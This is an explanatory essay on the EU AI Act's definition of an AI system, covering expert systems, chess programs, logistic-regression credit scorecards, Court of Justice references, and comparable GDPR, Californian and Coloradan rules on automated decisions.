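A general-purpose program called an inference engine compares the rules with the facts about a patient. Given a fever and a stiff neck, it applies the first rule and adds "suspected meningitis" to the facts. The second rule now applies, so the program recommends the spinal tap. Nobody wrote a rule that leads directly from a stiff neck to a spinal tap, but the recommendation follows entirely from what the doctors wrote, and no training took place.

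The law-firm blog Data Protection Report calls this a contradiction, since the recital seems to exclude human-defined rules and then include systems made of them. The two passages could be reconciled by reading the excluded rules, those "to automatically execute operations", as instructions that tell the computer what to do at each step. An expert system's rules are statements about a subject such as medicine, and the engine determines which of them to use and in what order. On this reading, a program is conventional if people wrote the procedure, and AI if people wrote only the knowledge and left the procedure to a general method of reasoning.

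That reading gives both passages a purpose, but it makes the classification depend on a programmer's choice of style. Anyone could rewrite the two medical rules as nested if-statements that give each patient the same advice as before. The original would be an AI system and the rewritten version would not, although both use the same knowledge from the same doctors. With thousands of rules, the rewritten program would become unmanageable, so the distinction has some practical meaning for large systems but little for small ones.

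However a court resolves this, the EU's test covers both learned models and an uncertain share of the software whose rules people wrote. To fall outside the definition, a company has to show that nobody trained its program and that the program executes rules without reasoning from them.

The European Commission made that harder to show by describing the second family very broadly. Its guidelines list knowledge bases, expert systems, symbolic reasoning, and "search and optimisation methods", which the Council had deleted along with the 2021 annex. The Commission says such systems can reason through operations such as sorting, searching, matching and chaining, but conventional software also routinely sorts, searches and matches.

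The guidelines present early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. Later, in a passage about self-driving cars, they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" among systems typically based on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules. Both statements can be true if only some medical expert systems are AI, but the Commission gives no criterion for telling which ones are.

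### Databases, dashboards and a chess program

In its guidelines, the European Commission also describes systems outside the definition. It says they may be able to infer "in a narrow manner" but have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. The four groups are basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple prediction and programs that assist mathematical optimization. The description of the optimization group includes a disputed reference to logistic regression, which matters most for credit scoring.

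Basic data processing follows fixed instructions from people, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database query that finds everyone who bought a certain product last month, a standard spreadsheet, and software that calculates a population average from a survey. These cases are easy in practice, but the database query is slightly awkward in theory because it sorts and matches records, which the guidelines treat as ways for a knowledge-based system to reason.

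The Commission also excludes software that only describes data, tests hypotheses or draws charts. A sales dashboard that shows totals, regional averages and trends is excluded, provided it doesn't recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote. A trend line is often a regression fitted to past sales. If the dashboard extends that line by one month, it makes a prediction, which is one of the outputs in Article 3(1), even though the fitting procedure is the same. This exclusion therefore depends on what the software delivers, while the rest of the definition depends on how developers built the system.

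Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses a minimax algorithm. The program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it could reach, perhaps by giving 9 points for a queen and 5 for a rook. It then assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A could lead to a score of +3 or −2, depending on the reply, and move B to +1 or 0. The program picks B, because the worst result of B is 0 and the worst result of A is −2.

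The chess program needs no training, as the Commission points out, and if a programmer chose the scores, it clearly counts as conventional software on a learned-versus-written test. But it uses minimax, a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among AI techniques. It also fits the reading that reconciled the two halves of recital 12 at least as well as the expert system does, because people supply the rules of chess and a scoring formula, and a general procedure works out a move that nobody specified. Data Protection Report made a similar complaint about the draft, asking why a rule-based approach should take a chess program out of scope when other rule-based approaches are in scope. The final text contains the same examples.

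A small change to the scores would change how the program is classified. Some chess developers let an optimizer adjust the piece values to fit the results of thousands of recorded games. The search stays the same, but a queen might be worth 9.4 points instead of 9. The program would then have learned from data, so the Commission's reason for excluding it would no longer apply. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, went further in 2020 and began scoring positions with a small neural network while keeping a conventional search.

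### Prediction systems excluded for their performance

The last group raises the opposite problem, because it excludes systems that did get their behaviour from data. According to the European Commission, a system is outside the definition if its performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even though it may technically rely on machine learning. Examples include a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average, a predictor that always gives a share's historical average price, and a help desk's estimate of how long it takes to resolve a request.

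Nobody is likely to want an AI audit of a seven-day average. But read literally, the wording also excludes any system whose performance a basic rule could match, even if the system doesn't use such a rule. Suppose a hospital buys a neural network to forecast how many patients will miss their appointments each day. If its forecasts are no better than the clinic's average, the network falls outside the definition, however opaque it is. If the vendor then improves the forecasts enough to beat that average, the network becomes an AI system.

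Anyone applying this test would also have to choose a measure of error, collect suitable data, build the simple alternative and compare the two, and the result could change with next year's patients. The Act defines performance as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which does little to help decide whether something is an AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls performance a strange excuse for placing AI techniques out of scope. It was commenting on the draft guidelines, but the sentence it criticised was kept unchanged.

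A narrower reading is more plausible. The heading refers to "simple prediction systems", and every example is an average or trivial estimate, so the Commission may have meant only systems that actually work that way. This reading would settle the case of the hospital's network, but not which rules count as "basic". Graham's word counting could well be a basic statistical learning rule, but his filter also matches the standard example of supervised learning elsewhere in the guidelines, a spam filter that learns patterns from messages people have labelled as "spam" or "not spam".

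ICCL also makes a legal argument based on Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Because the three are joined by "or", ICCL argues that any one of them is enough. A system that learns from data would then qualify however simple the result, and the Commission would have no basis for excluding systems that it admits can infer. The recital does support this reading. Its reference to "simpler" traditional software gives the Commission some support for treating simplicity as relevant, but that description does not easily apply to a model fitted to data.

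Put side by side, the Commission's examples show that knowing how a system got its rules is not enough to predict the verdict.

| System | Where its behaviour came from | Verdict in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled mail | Learned from data | AI system |
| Forecast that repeats last week's average | Calculated from data | Not an AI system |
| Early expert system for diagnosis | Rules from medical experts | AI system |
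| Minimax chess program without training | Rules from programmers | Not an AI system |
| Database query for recent customers | Rules from programmers | Not an AI system |

Data Protection Report suggests that the real dividing line is complexity, so that systems with basic rules are excluded and systems with complex rules are covered, whoever wrote the rules. This explains most of the table, but not why the chess program is excluded, since a strong chess program is far more complex than two doctors' rules about meningitis, which are covered.

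Excluding simple systems is reasonable because anyone can check an average by hand, so it lacks the opacity that makes learned models worrying. But simple predictions can still harm people. A benefits office might decide whom to investigate by looking up the average fraud rate in each claimant's postcode. This would penalize honest people for where they live, even though the office, if perhaps not the claimants, could see how the calculation works.

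### The case for a loose definition

The European Commission says that the definition "should not be applied mechanically", that each system needs its own assessment, and that no complete list of AI and non-AI systems is possible. On this view, the contradictions matter less than they seem, because the examples illustrate a judgement that officials have to make anyway. A fixed rule would also be easier to game, as the rewritten medical program shows.

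The Commission's other, more persuasive defence is that most AI systems carry no duties under the Act, whose prohibitions, high-risk requirements and transparency rules apply only to particular uses. Kaminski defended broad definitions in American law on the same ground. Data Protection Report draws on the point to advise companies to check first whether a tool's use is high-risk or subject to transparency duties and, only if it is, to ask whether the tool is an AI system. For prohibited practices, it suggests focusing on the practice itself, since anything on that list probably creates serious risks under other laws too.

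The definition still matters for listed high-risk uses, such as when an employer ranks job applicants or an agency assesses benefit claims. The Act sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the high-risk rules and up to 7% for prohibited practices. An employer told to assess each system individually has little certainty, and two careful lawyers could follow that instruction and disagree.

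The guidelines also don't bind courts or national regulators, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what Article 3(1) means. That court has held repeatedly that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The exclusion for human-defined rules and the inclusion of knowledge-based systems are not in the article, so both depend on how judges read the word "infers".

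### The European Law Institute's three factors

In late 2024, while the Commission was still consulting on its guidelines, the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of jurists based in Vienna, proposed a more structured form of judgement. Its "three-factor approach" asks:

- how much data or specialist knowledge went into the system's development
- how much new know-how the system creates while it operates
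- how far the right output is formally undetermined, so that a person doing the same task would need to use discretion

Each factor is a matter of degree, and a system counts as an AI system when the factors are strong enough together. A payroll program should score low on all three. It contains some knowledge of tax law, but it creates no know-how, and each payslip has one correct answer. Graham's word table draws on 8,000 messages and is used to decide something people can disagree about, so it scores on the first and third factors even if it stops learning. A large diagnostic expert system scores on the same two, because it contains the knowledge of many doctors and makes a judgement that normally requires a doctor.

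Data and human knowledge count equally under the first factor. ELI therefore accepts the implication of recital 12 that the Act does not separate learned from written rules, and looks for a different basis for classifying both. This approach gives a better reason for including the expert system than the guidelines do. It also avoids excluding a system because of its age or poor performance.

The approach does less to help people agree on how to classify a system. Know-how and discretion have no units of measurement, so officials could disagree about a minimax chess program, for example. Its programmer may have supplied only a modest amount of chess knowledge. It is debatable whether finding a strong move counts as creating know-how. The third factor is also debatable, because chess has exact rules but no player can calculate the best move in most positions. Two officials who disagreed would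 at least know which factor they disagreed about. The Commission did not adopt the approach in its final guidelines.

### Two questions from Sofia

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria made the first two references to the Court of Justice about the AI Act. A national court makes such a reference when it needs an interpretation of EU law to decide a case. Both references concern software that may not be AI.

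In the first case, C-806/24, the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions that the Bulgarian judge sent in November 2024, including whether a customer may learn which algorithm calculated an invoice and with what parameters, and whether a court may demand the source code and "black box data".

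The judge does not ask whether the billing software is an AI system. The judge cites Article 3(1) several times, but always that of a consumer-protection directive, not the AI Act. In one question the judge writes of invoices generated "by means of artificial intelligence or another automated system" without distinguishing the two, though the distinction matters a great deal under the AI Act. One disputed charge is compensation for ending a contract early, which the questions describe as the difference between the standard and promotional monthly fees for the months remaining. If the fees were 30 and 20 leva and eight months were left, the customer would owe (30 − 20) × 8 = 80 leva. A person wrote that formula, and nothing in the questions suggests that training set any part of it. Under recital 12, software that only applies the formula should be outside the Act.

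The same judge sent a second set of questions about the dispute in July 2025, as case C-502/25. The Court of Justice rejected that request as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because it contained too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The order covers only the second request, and *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the first, C-806/24, as undecided in May 2026.

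The other reference, C-245/25, comes from a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. A court expert prepared a report using software made for a market outside the EU. The expert changed the software's settings to suit European standards and checked the results against professional knowledge. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, refers instead to actuarial arithmetic.

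Here the judge asks about a later stage of classification, namely whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert whose report the court will rely on. The wording again presents automation and AI as alternatives, but under the Act only an AI system can be high-risk. If MLex's description is right, the answer could depend on details missing from the question. A simulator that applies equations of motion entered by engineers looks like conventional software. But some accident simulators also search for the speeds that best reproduce the skid marks and the vehicles' final positions, and the Commission's reference to search and optimization methods might bring those simulators within the definition of an AI system.

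Neither case is likely to settle what "infers" means. Smith argues that neither can succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least not yet, and that both have structural problems besides timing. In the insurers' case, the Court could also answer the question without deciding whether the simulator infers anything, by reading the high-risk list literally. The list covers AI intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law. EU Law Radar notes that an expert is not a judicial authority, so a literal reading excludes the software, although errors and opacity create the same risk for the judgment whoever runs the program.

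## Credit scorecards and the dispute over logistic regression

Many lenders judge loan applicants with a scorecard, which gives points for facts such as income and past late payments. The points often come from logistic regression, a well-established statistical method. The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a scorecard's provider has to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight, but only if the scorecard is an AI system. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system deal with logistic regression in a single paragraph, and readers disagree about what that paragraph excludes.

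### From a formula to a table of points

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a loan, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is a fact about the borrower, each w is the weight of that fact, and b is a constant. If z is 0, p is 50%, and if z is 2, p is about 88%. A person chooses the formula, and training finds the b and weights that best fit past repayments and defaults. SpamAssassin's perceptron works in much the same way, so a model known as a neural network in one field can look much like a model known as a regression in another.

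The odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), equal e^z. Adding a fixed amount to z therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is why a lender can turn the model into points that a clerk can add up. At Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, Tabea Naeven and Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. They counted a payment more than 90 days overdue as a default and followed the usual steps in the industry:

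1. Divide each variable into ranges, called bins.
2. Give each bin a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the share of good borrowers in the bin divided by the share of defaulters in it. In one trial binning, people who earned 9,900 or more a month made up 13.7% of the good borrowers and 8.7% of the defaulters, so their bin gets ln(0.137 / 0.087), or about 0.45.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these values, which produces one weight for each variable.
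4. Scale the results so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. The points for a bin are then its weight of evidence × the variable's weight × 20 / ln 2.

One variable is how often a borrower has paid between 30 and 59 days late. On the first scorecard, the bin for "never" has a weight of evidence of 0.532. With a regression weight of about 0.51, this gives 0.532 × 0.51 × 28.9, which rounds to 8 points. One late payment gives −13 points, and two or more give −28. A borrower with no such late payments therefore scores 21 points more than a borrower with one, which means slightly more than double the odds of repayment. The printed card shows only the ranges and their whole-number points.

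### What the verdict changes for a lender

The AI Act's entry on credit scoring classifies systems by their intended function. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, it covers any AI system intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, even if a credit agency runs the system and a different company makes the decision. It excludes systems that assess only companies and those mainly intended to detect financial fraud. A system does not leave the high-risk category just because a loan officer makes the final decision.

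One of the draft's examples is a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number representing creditworthiness, which is a fair description of a scorecard. But the example begins with "An AI system", so it does not settle whether a scorecard is one. The European Commission says elsewhere in the draft that a system must first meet the definition in Article 3(1), and refers readers to its earlier guidelines for help. The passages on credit do not mention regression.

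Life and health insurers face the same gap, because the Act also lists risk assessment and pricing for their customers. The European Commission cites an AI system that reviews life insurance applications using mortality tables, which estimate each applicant's chance of dying within a given period. But such a table may contain little more than averages for each age, and the guidelines on the definition exclude systems that only predict an average.

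Banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and the Act does not treat a model used only for that purpose as high-risk. The exemption no longer applies if the bank also uses the model to score applicants. If a regression counts as AI at all, it can therefore be high-risk in one bank and exempt in another, even with the same weights.

The high-risk rules will apply to creditworthiness systems from 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing companies. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules to that date. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), the professional association Isaca is urging lenders to test their scoring for bias soon, because retraining a model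 takes months.

Older scorecards may remain exempt for longer. The European Commission says in its draft guidance that systems in service before the high-risk rules apply need not comply unless their design changes significantly, and that banking law's definition of a material change will help determine which changes count as significant. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the guidance may still change.

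### Two readings of paragraph 42

Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines on the definition excludes systems that improve mathematical optimization and systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission explains that "those models" have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use can be a sign that a system does not go beyond such processing.

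The paragraph can be read as excluding regression itself. "Those models" refers more naturally to regressions than to systems that speed something up. The remark about many years of use also fits regression better than a new machine learning tool. A footnote adds that systems already on the market benefit from the Act's exemption for older systems "in any case", which would mainly reassure companies that already run something like a scorecard.

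On the other reading, the paragraph excludes only tools that make other calculations faster, and regression is just an example of a calculation they might speed up. The word order and the examples that follow favour this reading. In one example, machine learning approximates the physics of clouds so that a weather forecast takes less computing time. In another, it predicts traffic on a satellite network to help allocate bandwidth. A scorecard is the product of a regression and does not make regressions faster, so on this reading the paragraph would not exclude it.

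The paragraph is technically unsound on either reading. Fitting a regression model requires optimization, but regression is not itself an optimization method. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that fitting any other machine learning model also requires optimization. If that were enough to put regression outside the Act, neural networks would be outside it too.

ICCL argues for the narrower exclusion, relying on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL says a logistic regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit involves the second kind, so the Act covers it. The argument is slightly stretched, because paragraph 45 is about systems that adjust themselves automatically and most scorecards stay fixed until someone refits them. But it fits the paragraph's apparent purpose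 of excluding technical aids that make no decisions about people.

ICCL's objection based on recital 12 also applies here, because paragraph 42 accepts that "those models" can infer. ICCL calls the reasoning about many years of use "bizarre" and says that a system's age should be irrelevant, since even the perceptron dates from the 1950s.

Law firms have summarized the paragraph differently. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* describes linear and logistic regression as the excluded systems. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* describes them as examples of methods that an excluded system would speed up. A bank relying on the first summary could conclude that its scorecard is outside the Act, while the second would leave the question open.

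The narrower reading of the exclusion is probably better in law, since it avoids most of the conflict with the recital and the guidelines do not bind courts. But many people in finance read the paragraph the other way because of its history.

### What banks asked for and what supervisors said

*Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that banks had tried to keep regression out of the AI Act since negotiations began. In late 2024, the Commission told representatives of the member states that it considered such techniques to be AI. This matched the Council's 2022 position, which had classed logistic regression as machine learning. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the draft guidelines, which appeared two months later, excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks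 had requested. The Commission had either changed its position or worded the guidelines in a way that made it appear so.

*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) charts the methods that 13 banks used for credit scoring and fraud detection. It appeared in the November 2025 supervision newsletter of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. According to a note under the chart, there is "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

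That uncertainty also affects the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which reports that ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring. The banks supplied this information themselves, and a bank that used only regression could reasonably have answered either way. Almost 80% of the sampled banks had started to assess their credit scoring tools against the Act, and some reported difficulties with its definitions.

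ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, called the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty" in its comments on the Digital Omnibus. It asked lawmakers to explicitly exclude "traditional deterministic statistical techniques," naming linear and logistic regression. "Deterministic" would be a poor criterion because a large neural network with fixed parameters can also give the same output for the same input every time.

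The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), also on the Digital Omnibus, made a more careful proposal, asking lawmakers to exclude generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. The ECB argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, so they lack the "black-box" character that the high-risk rules are meant to address. It did not argue that they fail to infer. Banking supervisors already examine these models closely, and the ECB thought further rules would add costs without materially reducing risk.

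This has the advantage of basing the exemption on a reason for regulating AI, rather than on the meaning of a verb. The claim about risk is weaker. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, yet a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable outcomes at about two-thirds the rate of the comparison group (a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67).

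A neural network was more accurate and less fair, with a ratio of 0.58, so the ECB has some grounds for treating simpler models more leniently. The results come from one lender and could differ for other portfolios, but they show that an easily read model can still seriously disadvantage a group. Transparency makes such a problem easier to find if somebody looks for it, and the high-risk rules would require the provider to look.

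The Digital Omnibus left Article 3(1) unchanged, but the Commission could still rewrite paragraph 42 of its guidelines without new legislation. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission said it would update the guidelines as new questions and use cases arose.

### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven looked for a way to treat similar borderline systems alike, wherever the legal threshold lies. They distinguish five levels of data's influence on how a system turns inputs into outputs. Each level adds a role for data, and one level is split in two.

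| Level | What the data determine | Typical example | Does it infer under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Ordinary logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
| 3a | A structure that people can read | Decision tree | Yes |
| 3b | A structure that exists only as similarities between cases | Comparison with the nearest past cases | Yes |
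| 4 | The features themselves, as well as how to use them | Deep neural network | Yes |

The last column gives the researchers' reading of the Act. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, they say, level 1 may fall outside the definition, and level 2 is borderline. If fitting a formula to data counts as deriving a model from it, the threshold could be as low as level 1. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't help with expert systems.

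Every level from 1 up produces a learned model, so a threshold above level 1 would group some learned models with hand-written rules. New York City's hiring rule, which covers checklists with fitted weights, sets a lower threshold.

### Two scorecards from the same records

The researchers then built two scorecards from the 150,000 records, one mostly automatically and the other mostly by hand. For both, they left out age and number of dependents on ethical grounds, trained on 70% of the records, and kept the rest for testing. They required every bin to hold at least 5% of the training records. With a few exceptions, they also required risk to move in only one direction from bin to bin, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower an applicant's score.

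For the first card, a decision tree chose the bins. The program tries possible split points and keeps the one that brings the largest fall in entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the proportion of each outcome in the group. Suppose 50 of 100 borrowers default. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1. If a split produces two groups of 50, one with 40 defaults and the other with 10, each group has an entropy of about 0.72, so the split reduces entropy by about 0.28. The program then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a limit. Another program then added variables to the regression one at a time, as long as each improved the predictions enough.

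For the second card, the researchers started with equal-sized bins and looked at the default rate in each. They then moved the split points by hand, trying to maximize a standard measure of how well a variable separates good borrowers from defaulters. They kept the variables that scored at least 0.02 on this measure and had bins that made intuitive sense. Only the last step, fitting the regression weights, was automatic.

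The cards performed almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.8517 for the first and 0.8502 for the second. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The first card was slightly further ahead in average precision, at 0.3737 against 0.3602, which is a better measure of how well a model picks out the rare defaulters.

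The points are also very similar. Consider an applicant who earns 4,000 a month, uses 25% of the available credit, has one mortgage and once paid between 30 and 59 days late:

| Fact about the applicant | Automated bins | Manual bins |
|---|---|---|
| One payment 30–59 days late | −13 | −14 |
| No payments 60–89 days late | 3 | 3 |
| No payments 90 or more days late | 6 | 6 |
| Uses 25% of credit limits | 13 | 16 |
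| Monthly income of 4,000 | −3 | −2 |
| Debts and living costs take 30% of income | 4 | Not used |
| One mortgage | Not used | 3 |
| Total, before each card's base score | 10 | 12 |

A two-point difference in score changes the odds of repayment by about 7%. The tree and the researchers produced the same bins for all three kinds of late payment, because those variables take only small whole numbers and so have few places to split. The cards differ more on income, where the tree produced eight ranges with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and the researchers produced five with round-number boundaries.

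Despite these similarities, Poretschkin and Naeven place the first card at level 3a, which means it has the capability to infer, and the second at level 1, where its status depends on how one reads paragraph 42. An inspector who looked only at the final model would find logistic regression in both and might treat them alike. The researchers conclude that the assessment has to consider the whole development process, including the tree, even though the tree produces no predictions and is not an AI system on its own.

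The verdicts also depend on the component with the highest level setting the level of the whole system, a rule the researchers say they introduced tacitly. The rule is simple to apply, but it means that one variable binned by a decision tree can determine the status of a scorecard whose other bins were all set by people. An average or a majority would be harder to justify in law, though, because the Act excludes only rules that people "solely" defined.

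Calling the manual bins level 0 is more debatable. The researchers chose the split points after studying default rates in the same data, and they repeatedly adjusted them to raise a numerical score. The tree did much the same thing, but faster and with a different score. The distinction therefore depends more on whether a person or a computer searched for the split points than on whether data shaped them.

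### How human edits change the level

An expert reviewing the automated card would probably merge two of its income ranges, 3,332.5 to 3,920.5 and 3,920.5 to 4,621.5, because both give −3 points. Poretschkin and Naeven say that this leaves the card at level 3a, since the structure still comes from the tree. If the expert instead replaces the tree's split points with new ones, the card loses the tree's capability to infer.

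Under the researchers' rule, replacing only the income bins would not change the card's level, because a tree also built the ten ranges for credit limit use. If the expert redraws the bins for every variable, the card falls only to level 2, because the variables were still selected automatically. If the expert also chooses the variables, it falls to level 1. The two finished cards suggest that a lender could take all these steps and lose very little accuracy. If the high-risk rules applied only above level 2, a few days of an analyst's work might be enough to exempt a scorecard from them.

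The line between levels is not always clear. In a footnote, the researchers accept that a tree may reach only level 2 if it makes one or two splits among positions that someone could list in advance. With 99 possible positions, there are 4,851 ways to place two splits but about 1.7 trillion ways to place nine. The tree's bins for payments 30 to 59 days late have just two splits on a whole-number variable, so on their own they might belong at level 2. The bins for credit limit use have nine splits on a continuous variable and fit level 3a much better.

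The printed card shows none of this history. Boundaries such as 3,332.5 suggest that a computer chose them, but a lender could round them to 3,300, and an analyst might have a good reason to choose such a number. As with the SpamAssassin scores, an inspector needs the development records, which should include a log of the suggestions people accepted and those they replaced.

The ECB's proposal would not remove that need. It would exempt regression models used as "standalone statistical techniques", but not those that are part of a more complex AI system. The manual card fits the first description. The automated card ends in the same kind of regression, but a decision tree prepared its inputs, and the ECB does not say whether that makes it part of such a system.

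## Laws that regulate automated decisions whatever software makes them

A scorecard rejection has the same effect on a borrower whether an analyst or a decision tree chose the scorecard's bins. Some laws therefore use a function test, based on whether computation makes or strongly shapes an important decision about a person. An inspector applying this test can usually ignore the development records but has to find out how people used the program's output.

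### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR never mentions artificial intelligence, and any program can carry out automated processing.

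In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case, C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the applicant's data. The word "solely" had seemed to exempt credit agencies, because they only calculate the score and a bank then decides. If they were exempt, the applicant would be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which could not give one because it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

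The judges knew that SCHUFA used mathematical and statistical methods, but did not need to know whether a person or an optimizer had set the weights. Article 22 would therefore treat Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards the same way, although the AI Act might cover only one of them.

The Court gave no measure of when a lender draws strongly on a score. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that treats the score as one of ten equal factors probably does not draw strongly on it, but the cases in between are unclear. An inspector can compare scores with decisions, though a close match might only mean that the lender's other evidence supported the same decisions.

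### California's conditions for a human reviewer

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply a similar test to "automated decisionmaking technology", or ADMT. The term covers technology that handles personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking", either entirely or substantially. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

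- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements, as the agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The requirements apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses ADMT on them, explain the technology's logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

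An earlier draft also defined artificial intelligence. The agency deleted that definition and explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that the rules protect privacy whether or not they mention AI. One member of the public feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. Businesses worried instead that the rules would cover decades-old tools, such as those that work out who qualifies for a routine bonus. Some wanted ADMT limited to machine learning systems that make final decisions. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to these comments, the agency rejected both points and said that the definition covers any technology used in the way it describes.

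The earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final text covers only technology that replaces one. The law firm Littler, in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking*, points out that employers can therefore avoid the rules, even for tools that "infer or learn", by keeping a person meaningfully involved. For example, the rules exempt a neural network that ranks job applicants if a manager properly reviews its rankings, but they cover a formula that a recruiter typed in if it rejects people without human review.

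That result makes sense if the danger is that nobody checks, but less sense if people tend to accept what a computer tells them, as several commenters argued. Some said that employers had already used token human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144. The agency replied that a reviewer who has to analyse an output must also take the time to do so. But an inspector can't tell from the software whether a recruiter reviewed its rankings carefully or approved 300 of them in an afternoon. The inspector would need records of how long each review took and how often the recruiter disagreed with the ranking, and the two sides could still argue about what counts as analysis.

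### The wider test in California's employment rules

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules against discrimination, kept a broader definition. Its *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024) describes an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes decisions or helps humans make them. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports in *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* that the final rules took effect on 1 October 2025. They mainly confirm that an employer can break discrimination law by using such a system, and they require employers to keep related records for four years.

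These rules also apply whether or not the software learns. One of their examples is software that screens CVs for particular terms, which could be as simple as Graham's search for the word "click". An employer that rejects every CV containing "maternity leave" discriminates whether a manager chose the phrase or a model learned it from old hiring records.

### How Colorado dropped "infers"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on AI in the United States, never took effect. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems and, as Kaminski showed the state's task force, used the international definition of an AI system as one that "infers from the inputs" how to generate outputs. A developer of hand-written software could therefore argue that its product was not AI, even if it turned down many people.

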